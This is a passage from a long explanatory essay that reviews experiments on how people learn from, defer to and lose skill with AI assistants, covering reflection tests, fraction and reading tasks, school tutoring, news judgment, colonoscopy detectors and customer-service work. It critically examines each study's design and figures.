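The strategy spread only after Brinkmann and colleagues had adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilot studies, most of them with 10 or 20 learners. In the first, people who watched the strategy couldn't repeat it. In the second, the researchers also gave it to them in writing, but only 4 out of 10 could carry it out or describe it. In the fifth, simpler networks helped most people learn the strategy, but some also found it without having seen it. The researchers then hid the unexplored parts of the network and removed links that tempted people to avoid losses. They also dropped a requirement to take an exact number of losses, so that players only had to take a loss whenever one was on offer. In the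 last pilot, 9 out of 20 people imitated the strategy without error.

The final experiment shows that people can learn and preserve an AI's discovery, but not that they usually will. The discovery has to be too hard for people to make but easy enough for them to learn, and the researchers had trouble finding a task that met both conditions.

People also need to know whom to learn from. Participants saw each person's average score, and 87 percent of them chose the highest scorer available. In a computer simulation that Brinkmann and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, good strategies died out more easily when scores were noisy or learners relied less on them. Someone who asks an AI assistant for help with an essay doesn't usually see a score for the assistant's advice.

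An earlier experiment by the same research group was less encouraging. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) arranged players in chains of eight, with an algorithm second in half of them. The algorithm accepted early losses more readily than people did. The next person in the chain did better after watching it, but the improvement soon disappeared further along because people were less accurate at copying solutions that involved large losses.

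Several features of the 2022 experiment could explain why the improvement didn't last. People watched a 15-second animation and then had 15 seconds to enter their own moves, with no separate step for repeating what they had seen. They couldn't choose whom to watch, so a single bad copy was enough to break the chain. Half of the networks also rewarded people for avoiding large losses, so no simple rule worked everywhere. And the researchers had deliberately made the algorithm only about as good as a human player, which gave people less reason to imitate it.

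### Why copying taught people something here

The table compares these results with those of Rahwan and colleagues, who found that bare answers spread without improving anyone's first attempt at the next problem.

| Task | People who succeed alone | Does one rule solve every problem? | Effect of copying on unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test (2014) | 20–28% | No | None detected |
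| Safe boxes, easy | 40% | Yes | Small, not significant |
| Safe boxes, hard | 8% | Yes | Clear gain |
| Reward networks | Under 1% | Yes | Clear gain |

Bare solutions seem to teach something lasting only when the problems share a rule, because each new solution then narrows down what the rule could be. But a shared rule isn't enough, since the easy safe boxes had one and copying added little.

Difficulty appears to explain the rest. Copying improved unaided performance most on tasks that hardly anyone could solve alone, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that only the two versions of the safe-box game make a fair comparison. If this pattern is real, a pupil who asks an AI assistant for help with exercises she could have worked out alone has little to gain from seeing the solution and is likely to think less about it. She has more to gain when she is stuck, provided she can follow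 the solution.

It is harder to say how much practice mattered. In the safe-box game, a player who copied an order went straight on to the next box. In the reward networks, everyone had to solve each network alone after watching, which made it obvious if they had merely followed along. That sounds like a good way to learn, and Derex and Boyd similarly suggest giving people a few solutions and encouraging them to investigate for themselves. But Brinkmann and colleagues never ran their final task without the solo practice. When they introduced it in the third pilot, only 2 out of 10 people more or less learned the strategy. Simplifying the task got most people to learn it. Practice may help, but it wasn't enough for most people when the strategy was too complicated.

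*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites some more direct evidence that it matters when people see a solution. In three experiments, people judged the nutrients in meals with help from an AI. They learned from the AI's explanations when it didn't also recommend an answer, and from a correct explanation that came after they had given their own answer. Telling people to learn may matter less than what they do with the material. The same paper cites classic memory experiments in which people who processed words in the same way remembered about as many whether or not they had been told to learn them.

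Even a well-learned rule can be a problem if people don't know when to stop using it. In *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies*, researchers taught problem-solving strategies to German, BaYaka and Bandongo children. In all three societies, children who had learned a strategy by watching someone were more likely to stick to it in a later test than children who had found it by trial and error. On two navigation tasks, only the German children showed this difference.

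Nobody knows whether the adults in the reward-network experiment would have been just as inflexible, because they never faced a network on which the AI players' strategy of accepting losses was the wrong one. That strategy was the worse plan on about 9 percent of the networks that Brinkmann and colleagues originally generated, but the researchers removed those networks because such networks had confused people in a pilot.

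## The reflection test with an AI assistant at hand

In the 2014 experiment, people had to solve each reflection problem alone before they could see anyone else's answer. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, replaced the neighbours with an AI assistant and let people ask it before they had thought about the problem. The assistant gave one answer with a short explanation, and the answer was wrong about half the time.

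They ran three experiments and published their hypotheses in advance. The experiments, including a small online check of the first one, cover 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Participants worked on seven problems of the bat-and-ball kind, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them. Each problem had a ChatGPT window beside it, which participants could use or ignore. A hidden instruction made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a brief justification. If the bat-and-ball problem had been included, a participant might have read a confident explanation of why the ball costs 10 cents. The chatbot behaved normally on any other subject.

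| | Participants | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 359, in a laboratory | 121 had no assistant, 238 could use it |
| Study 2 | 485, in a laboratory and online | 228 had 30 seconds per problem, 257 had no limit |
| Study 3 | 450, online | 238 received pay and feedback, 212 received neither |

Participants in Study 3 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was correct. In Studies 2 and 3, everyone had the assistant for all but one randomly placed problem, which served as a baseline.

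### Accuracy followed the assistant

People in Study 1 opened the chat on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent.

| Study 1 | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

These figures include the problems on which people never opened the chat. Accuracy rose by about 25 points when the assistant was right and fell by about 14 (15 in the paper's abstract) when it was wrong.

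Wrong advice did less damage than the 80 percent figure suggests. People consulted the assistant on 53 percent of the problems where it was wrong and followed it on 80 percent of those, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of such problems. Accuracy fell by only 14 points, so in about a third of the cases where people followed wrong advice, they would otherwise have answered correctly. In the rest, they would probably have been wrong anyway, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first.

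People with the assistant did slightly better overall, even though it was wrong half the time. Averaged across the two kinds of problem, they got about 51 percent right, compared with 46 percent for people without it. If they had behaved the same way with a less accurate assistant, they would have done as well as people without one if it was right about 36 percent of the time.

Average confidence was also higher with the assistant, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In Study 3, which asked about confidence after every problem, people were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right. More confident answers were still more often correct, but the confidence ratings were of little use for spotting bad advice.

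In 2014, the right answer spread through three of the four connected groups even though only a minority gave it at first. People resisted a wrong answer from the assistant much less. One likely reason is that Rahwan's participants could see answers of 5 and 10 side by side, and the disagreement gave them a reason to check. The assistant gave a single answer, and when that answer was wrong, it matched most people's first impression. Shaw and Nave didn't test what happens when someone sees two assistants disagree.

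### Time pressure, pay and temperament

The next table separates out the people who opened the chat on at least two problems. The last column shows how everyone in the same condition did on the one problem without the assistant.

| Condition | Frequent users, assistant right | Frequent users, assistant wrong | Everyone, no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit (Study 2) | 80% | 20% | 47% |
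| 30 seconds per problem (Study 2) | 71% | 12% | 33% |
| No pay or feedback (Study 3) | 77% | 27% | 42% |
| Pay and feedback (Study 3) | 85% | 41% | 64% |

Everyone did worse under the time limit, but hurried people with a correct assistant still did far better than unhurried people without one. Pay and feedback helped in every column. With both, people rejected wrong advice they had asked for 42 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. The gap between the first two columns stayed very large throughout and was still 44 points with pay and feedback.

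Participants chose how often to use the assistant, so part of the difference between frequent users and other people may have existed already. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or never, and they scored about the same as people do without an assistant. They trusted AI less and liked effortful thinking more, but their scores on a short intelligence test were no different.

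Among people who asked the assistant and got wrong advice, trust in it was the strongest predictor of following that advice. Across the three studies, someone one standard deviation higher in trust had more than four times the odds of following the advice rather than correcting it. Someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, the psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thought, had about half the odds, and someone one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test had lower odds still. The trust figure needs some caution because people rated their trust after finishing the problems. Someone who had just relied on the assistant six times may have reported trusting it for that reason.

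### Is AI a third system of thought?

The usual division of thinking into intuition and deliberation assumes that all thinking happens inside the head. Shaw and Nave propose that AI is now a third system, System 3, which works outside the brain, runs automatically on patterns in data and responds to what the user types. They argue that having it available changes how people use intuition and deliberation. A fluent answer can arrive before an intuition has formed, or make deliberation seem unnecessary. An answer that looks odd can instead prompt people to deliberate.

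The theory distinguishes several routes to an answer, including cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning, and cognitive surrender, in which she accepts the assistant's answer without checking it. In an extreme form of surrender, which Shaw and Nave call autopilot, she doesn't look at the problem at all, as when a student pastes in a question without reading it.

This is a helpful description of what people might do, but the experiments don't show that AI should count as a separate system. A neighbour's answer also comes from outside the brain and can save someone the trouble of thinking. It would be evidence for a separate system if people treated an AI's answer differently from the same answer given by a person, but none of the three studies included a human adviser.

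It is also hard to tell which route someone took. Shaw and Nave inferred it from how people answered when they had consulted the assistant and its advice was wrong. The researchers counted following the advice as surrender, and rejecting it and getting the problem right as offloading. Across all three studies, 73 percent of these cases were surrender and 20 percent were offloading. In the other 7 percent, people rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong. Pay and feedback raised offloading to 37 percent, and time pressure cut it to 6 percent.

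These labels don't fit everyone. A person counts as having surrendered even if she worked on the problem for a minute and arrived at 10 cents before finding that the assistant agreed. Someone who reads the wrong advice, ignores it and does the algebra herself counts as having offloaded, although she delegated nothing. The figures also leave out thoughtless acceptance of right answers, which may be the most common kind of surrender, because it looks the same as acceptance after careful checking. The 73 percent is best read as how often people failed to correct wrong advice they had asked for.

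### People who stopped saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't check an answer can still admit to not knowing. In July 2026, Constantin reported on the technology news site The Next Web that access to AI advice had cut "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 percent and accuracy from 27 to 9 percent (*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), who ran five experiments with 3,132 people.

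Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name.

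In the first experiment, people could put the questions to the live model, which failed to reply about a tenth of the time. After that, the researchers showed people a random one of three replies recorded for each question in that experiment. Only 2 of the 18 recorded replies would count as correct under the paper's answer key. One is a green turtle, and the other is a football team in white shirts with blue trim, which passes because the key accepts "white", although the film has white and red. Someone who copied the advice every time would therefore score about 11 percent.

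| Experiment | People | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded replies | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice appears without being requested | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The second column counts everyone who took part, but the percentages for the last three experiments cover only the people who had no money at stake. The largest of the five falls, from 44 to 3 percent, was in Experiment 1b. The fall in accuracy from 27 to 9 percent is an average over the groups with no money at stake in Experiments 2 to 4. Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

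The unpaid groups with AI got 9 percent of the questions right, close to the 11 percent that blind copying would produce, and about 89 percent wrong. Unpaid people without AI got about 45 percent wrong and answered "I don't know" to about 28 percent. If people had used the advice only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", their share of right answers would have stayed the same or risen slightly. Instead it fell by two thirds, which means many people must have abandoned a right answer they could have given, or never looked for it.

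The design can't measure how much AI advice lowers accuracy in general, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't claim a general effect. When they tried the questions on ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three models failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but were frequently right on the others. The researchers didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. If people do, that would often be an improvement, since they would be replacing blanks with correct answers.

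### Is it reasonable to follow the assistant?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what people had reason to believe, and nobody had told them that the AI was nearly always wrong. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, gives the example of a detective who rationally names the wrong culprit because the evidence is misleading.

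The philosopher Levy, discussing the reflection test as taken without AI, argues that the wording of the bat-and-ball problem hints that the answer is 10 cents. Taking hints from other people usually works, so some of those who get the problem wrong may be reasoning well from a misleading hint. If he is right, a participant who received wrong advice from the chatbot had two sources for the same wrong answer, the chatbot and the wording of the problem.

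The case for deferring is even stronger when the source has a good record. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out what philosophers call the track-record argument. Suppose an assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, and a user who can't tell which answers are wrong overrules ten at random. On average, she rejects 9.5 right answers and has a chance to correct only 0.5 wrong ones. She would do better to let the assistant's answers replace her own reasoning altogether.

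Lange rejects that conclusion because a user may know something the system has not considered, and because an expert who always defers may lose her expertise. He thinks people should normally defer to a system that is reliably better than they are, but treat its answer as one reason among others. They should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if it keeps making mistakes, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence it probably did not consider.

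The experiments with pay partly test whether people had good reasons for deferring to the AI. If they followed it only because they thought it knew best, those offered money for right answers should have consulted it at least as often as the others. In the last three film experiments, half of the people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Where asking the AI was optional, they asked on fewer of the six questions than unpaid people did (an average of 4.9 versus 5.4 in Experiment 2, and 4.5 versus 5.3 in Experiment 3). Their accuracy was also higher, at 14 to 17 percent compared with 7 to 11 percent. They had no feedback, so some of them must already have doubted the AI or thought they could do better elsewhere, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked the answers up. Some of the deference among unpaid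 people therefore came from not caring whether they were right.

Most of the effect remained when money was at stake, though. In Experiment 3, people with AI and money at stake still said "I don't know" only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those without AI. At the rates in that experiment, the average person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and the average person without it about 3 cents, while leaving everything blank would cost nothing. But when gains and losses are equal, it pays to give any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and people with AI and money at stake in Experiment 2 rated their confidence at 74 out of 100. Their choices made sense given their beliefs, and their mistake was believing the AI.

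The pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study provide a better test because anyone with a little algebra can check the price of a ball, while a film detail is hard to verify just by thinking. With pay and feedback, people accepted wrong advice much less often, 58 percent of the time compared with 80, and right advice slightly more often, 92 percent compared with 88. If the feedback had merely taught them to distrust the assistant, they would have rejected more of its right answers too. To become more selective, they had to look at the problems themselves. Many of those without pay or feedback could probably have caught the mistakes, but didn't try.

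That doesn't make them irrational either, since they gained nothing by being right. It is harder to defend the people who were paid and got feedback but still followed 58 percent of the wrong advice. They received some of that advice before they had seen the assistant make a mistake. Each person received about three wrong answers, and if people followed the first one at the usual rate of 80 percent, they followed the later ones a little under half the time. By Lange's standard, repeated errors should have made them check, but some may not have been able to. Levy cites an experiment in which people chose wrongly 27 percent of the time even after researchers removed the tempting answer and promised them that one of the four remaining options was correct.

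Shaw and Nave gave the same people both pay and feedback, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. People who received both solved 63 percent of the problems correctly with the assistant and 64 percent without it, so an assistant that was wrong half the time didn't help them. People who received neither solved 50 percent correctly with it and 42 percent without it.

The objection is therefore largely right. Following an assistant is often the best way to get one question right, and Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender "is not inherently irrational". Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own outlet, that turning off thought can be good in many cases, but that education and health care are among the places where "we don't want that to be happening".

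In the same interview, Nave compared critical thinking to a muscle and worried that humans may lose the capacity to think. Both sets of experiments measured how much people relied on an AI while they had it, in a single session, and neither tested them afterwards, so they don't directly address that fear. The one problem without an assistant in Studies 2 and 3 came at a random point and served only as a baseline. Someone who followed the chatbot on every problem might have reasoned just as well the next day, or even better if she had read some of the correct explanations. To find out, researchers would have to test people after their access ends.

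### One assistant's mistake or ten

The experiments also understate one danger of a shared assistant. Shaw and Nave decided at random, separately for each person and problem, whether the chatbot would be right, so on any one problem about half the people with access would have got the right answer by asking. If a real assistant makes a consistent mistake, everybody who asks that question gets the same wrong answer.

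Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten questions and always consult an assistant. They follow wrong advice 80 percent of the time, as in Study 1, and otherwise end up with the right answer. In one version, they all share an assistant that is wrong on one question. In another, ten assistants have 100 users each, and each assistant is wrong on a different question.

| | One assistant | Ten assistants |
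|---|---|---|
| Questions on which anyone gets wrong advice | 1 | 10 |
| People who answer such a question wrongly | 800 | 80 |
| Wrong answers in total | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that another person, picked at random, disagrees with someone who is wrong | 20% | 92% |
| Questions that a majority vote gets wrong | 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier example of twenty people sharing a source, average accuracy is the same in both versions, here 92 percent. But a colleague is far less likely to contradict a wrong answer when everyone shares one assistant. Having ten assistants helps only if the colleague uses a different one, and people in the same office or school may well all use the same one.

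Even with a single assistant, 200 people still have the right answer. In 2014, right answers often won from about that starting share, but only among people who could see one another's answers and check them easily. In Girard and colleagues' version, where checking was harder, whichever answer was ahead at the start stayed ahead, and here that would be the wrong one. The advantage of having ten assistants also depends on their making different mistakes, which researchers have to measure. If all ten were wrong on the same question, 800 people would again answer it wrongly, and asking a colleague with a different assistant would rarely help.

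## What people can do after the assistant is taken away

Shaw and Nave did not test people after the chatbot was taken away, but Liu and colleagues did, in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. People answered five questions with or without the assistant and then three alone.

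Participants could skip any problem. They received the same pay however well they did, and wrong answers had no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision to give up. The table shows how the 1,058 people in the final analysis did on the last three problems.

| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
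| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row has the largest gap and is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by asking it for answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If both groups began with the same share of people who were weak at fractions, about 44 such people remained in the AI group. If they had all scored zero, the rest of that group would have averaged 75 percent, about the same as the people without AI. The uneven exclusions could therefore explain the whole gap.

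Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in the second experiment they fixed it by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the assistant appeared. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the assistant. The gap in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 12 points, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant. In the reading experiment both gaps were significant, though the groups were small.

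### Less able or less willing?

People are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so some of the drop may be due to reduced effort. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so giving up lowers accuracy. Among the problems people attempted in the second fractions experiment, those who had used AI solved about 79 percent, compared with about 83 percent for those without it. In reading, the figures were about 83 and 90 percent.

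By this estimate, giving up accounts for roughly a third of the gap in fractions and a little under half in reading, assuming people would have done as well on the problems they skipped as on the ones they tried. But people tend to skip problems they find hard, so they would probably have done worse, and giving up probably explains less of the gap.

But effort also affects the answers people do enter. Someone impatient to finish can type the first fraction that comes to mind, and the researchers will record a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's third study, pay and feedback raised unaided accuracy by 22 points, more than any difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A loss of motivation could therefore produce all of their results without any loss of ability. Repeating the experiment with a payment for each right answer at the end would help settle this, because money can make people try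 harder without giving them a skill they lack.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. After watching problems get solved in seconds, people may find their own pace unbearably slow. And people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can. If the first explanation is right, the effect might wear off after a short break. We can't tell from the experiments, since everyone took the test immediately.

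### People who wanted answers and people who wanted hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people who had the assistant how they had used it. The scores from before the assistant appeared can be calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved before | Solved after | Skipped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
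| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| None available | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the apparent harm from asking for answers, and the lack of it from asking for hints, may partly reflect differences between the people. In the last two rows, hardly anyone used AI and both groups started at about the same level, yet the people who had turned the assistant down finished 12 points ahead of those who were never offered it. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more determined to begin with, in a way that three easy fractions don't measure. Similarly, many of those who asked for answers may have been in a hurry from the start.

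This is why correlations from surveys are weaker evidence than experiments. A survey of these people would find a gap of 24 points between those who used AI for answers and those who didn't use it, while the randomized groups differ by 6. Adjusting for earlier ability would hardly have helped, because the groups had about the same scores beforehand. Surveys like the one by Choudhuri and colleagues also depend on people noticing whether they are learning, and in several of the studies below people didn't notice.

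The earlier scores also help to distinguish a loss from a missed gain. Taken together, the 308 people with the assistant scored about 4 points lower at the end than on the easy fractions at the start, while those without it scored 1 point higher. This difference of about 5 points has a standard error of about 3, so it could be due to chance. Part of it may also be improvement that the group with the assistant missed, because those without it had just practised on 11 problems and seen the correct solution after every mistake.

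### A tutor that kept the answer to itself

To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to decide who gets which kind. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). The trial covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. In each session, pupils first practised material their teachers had already covered, with their notes and textbook, and then took an exam without any resources.

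One group practised with a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Another used a tutor that ran on the same model, with instructions to give hints one step at a time without revealing the whole solution. The instructions also included the solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make. The third group had no AI.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
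|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If pupils without AI averaged 60 marks on the exam, a 17 percent reduction would put the chatbot group at about 50.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues describe how pupils used each tool. Those with the open chatbot often asked for the solution and copied it. They didn't think this had made them learn less or do worse on the exam. Those with the tutor more often asked for help with a step or tried their own answer first.

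The guided tutor prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did only about as well on the mathematics exam as pupils who had practised with a textbook and no AI, despite having by far the best practice scores. Practice scores alone would have badly misled a teacher about both AI groups.

The tutor also had two advantages over the open chatbot, because it withheld the solution and had access to the correct one. GPT-4 could make mistakes, so some pupils with the open chatbot may have studied wrong solutions. Wrong solutions can't fully explain this kind of harm, because the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the right answers and its users still did worse afterwards. But the trial can't separate the benefit of the tutor's hints from the benefit of its accuracy.

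AI help can also produce a clear gain. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, researchers tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. People who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while people who received none improved by 1.85 percent. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, though the difference was not significant. The comparison group here was easier to outperform than the one in Turkey, where pupils without AI still had their notes and textbook. Even so, the result shows that a machine's explanations can teach.

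### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

People can also learn very little from a chatbot that explains its reasons at length. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged whether each of four news headlines with pictures was real or fabricated by AI. Then they discussed these items with a chatbot that could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right verdict. After giving their final judgment, they judged four new items alone.

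When people were wrong at first, the conversations changed their minds 81 percent of the time, and accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average.

Rani and colleagues measured unaided performance twice in every session, before the chatbot was available and just after it was removed. Between the first session and the last, accuracy at the start of a session fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by a statistically significant 15.3 points, almost entirely because people mistook more fabricated items for real ones.

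The scores at the start of each session are the better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. After discussing eight items with a chatbot that gave reasons and sources, people were no better at judging the next ones. This result supports the paper's title but not the abstract's stronger suggestion that AI may degrade people's ability in the long term.

Rani and colleagues think the steeper fall at the end of sessions reflects fatigue or short-term dependence, from which people partly recovered before the next session. This would fit the idea that the effect Liu and colleagues found is brief. But the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the two measures are independent, so the recovery is uncertain.

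Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. People may simply have grown bored by the third session. The researchers had only 49 news items for all the sessions, so the later items may have been harder to judge. Of the original 105 participants, 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks.

Many participants believed they were learning. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the chatbot. One of them said in the first session that the chatbot had taught them nothing, but by the last session said it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. That is good advice, but it didn't help in the test, where people had to judge a headline and a picture by themselves.

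Guiding questions might work better. In the transcripts, when the chatbot asked them, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on fabricated items afterwards. The correlation with later performance was 0.29 and only just significant. Rani and colleagues looked at about twenty conversational strategies, so one result like that would be likely by chance. It is more believable because it is consistent with the Turkish trial, where the tool that held back the solution did no harm.

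### Doctors who had a polyp detector on some days

Evidence from working life has one advantage over the evidence above because the people studied already had the skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detectors mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a detector in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others.

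The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI detector arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth. This is the clinical result that Bengio and colleagues cite.

The fall occurred at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed it. But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier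 rates had been partly due to luck.

Another figure from the same three months is hard to explain by a loss of skill alone. On days when the detector was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had a detector, though the difference was not quite significant. If only their unaided skill had declined, the detector should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But the rates with and without the detector would also both fall if the new patients had fewer adenomas or if doctors had less time for each patient.

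Budzyń and colleagues instead use these numbers to suggest that trials of AI detectors may have made the technology look better than it is, because the doctors in the comparison group had become less attentive without it. This is possible, and it would be a problem for a whole field of research, but it depends on the fall being real.

If the decline was real, reduced attention is a more likely cause than lost knowledge. The 19 doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and the analysis includes only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies for each of them. So little use is unlikely to have erased what they knew about adenomas, but it could have made them search the screen less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when a detector was on. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classifies the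 Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that other researchers still have to confirm.

### Two longer studies of the same skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. The 13 doctors in the study did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without a detector, then with one, then without one again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

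| | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seemed to keep some of the improvement afterward, but this gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Neither group showed a significant loss. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

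For the experienced doctors, the margin of error makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a fall of about 5 points is still possible. The doctors in training are harder to judge. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and on average the group's final phase came 17 months after its first. Doctors in training normally improve over that much time, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

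Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the detector, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors relax while they have regular access and recover once they lose it. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on it less. The experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without, and some of them disliked the sound it made.

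A Japanese study makes the first of these explanations less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that put detectors in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period. Those who had found many adenomas beforehand went on improving in the rooms without a detector, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). It was not randomized, and three years of experience could have offset a small loss here too, but a loss of a fifth, like the one in Poland, should have been visible.

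### Customer-service agents when the system went down

Workers can also have more skill after using an assistant than they had before. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work*. The agents' company gave them an AI assistant at different times. It suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, change or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled agents gained the most, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality.

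The assistant occasionally broke down for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, and these outages accidentally tested how agents performed without it. During outages, their chats were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the assistant arrived. If agents had merely been relying on the assistant, their chats should have returned to their old length or become longer. The reduction was small for agents who had used it for a month and larger for those who had used it for three months or more, as one would expect if they were learning.

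Only agents who usually followed the assistant's suggestions kept the gain during outages. Those who often ignored them were no faster, even after long access to the assistant. Both groups were gaining experience, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But agents chose how much to follow the assistant, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

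Differences in the work may explain why this result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which the people who took the assistant's answers did worst. An agent who sends a suggested reply immediately sees how the customer responds. The same kinds of problem also recur, with payroll and account access making up half of all chats, so agents can reuse a good reply. In the experiment, the answer to a fraction problem was of no further use to someone who hadn't followed the steps. The agents' assistant had also learned from successful conversations, so its suggestions passed on the methods of the company's best agents. This is about as close as any of these studies comes to process contagion through a shared assistant.

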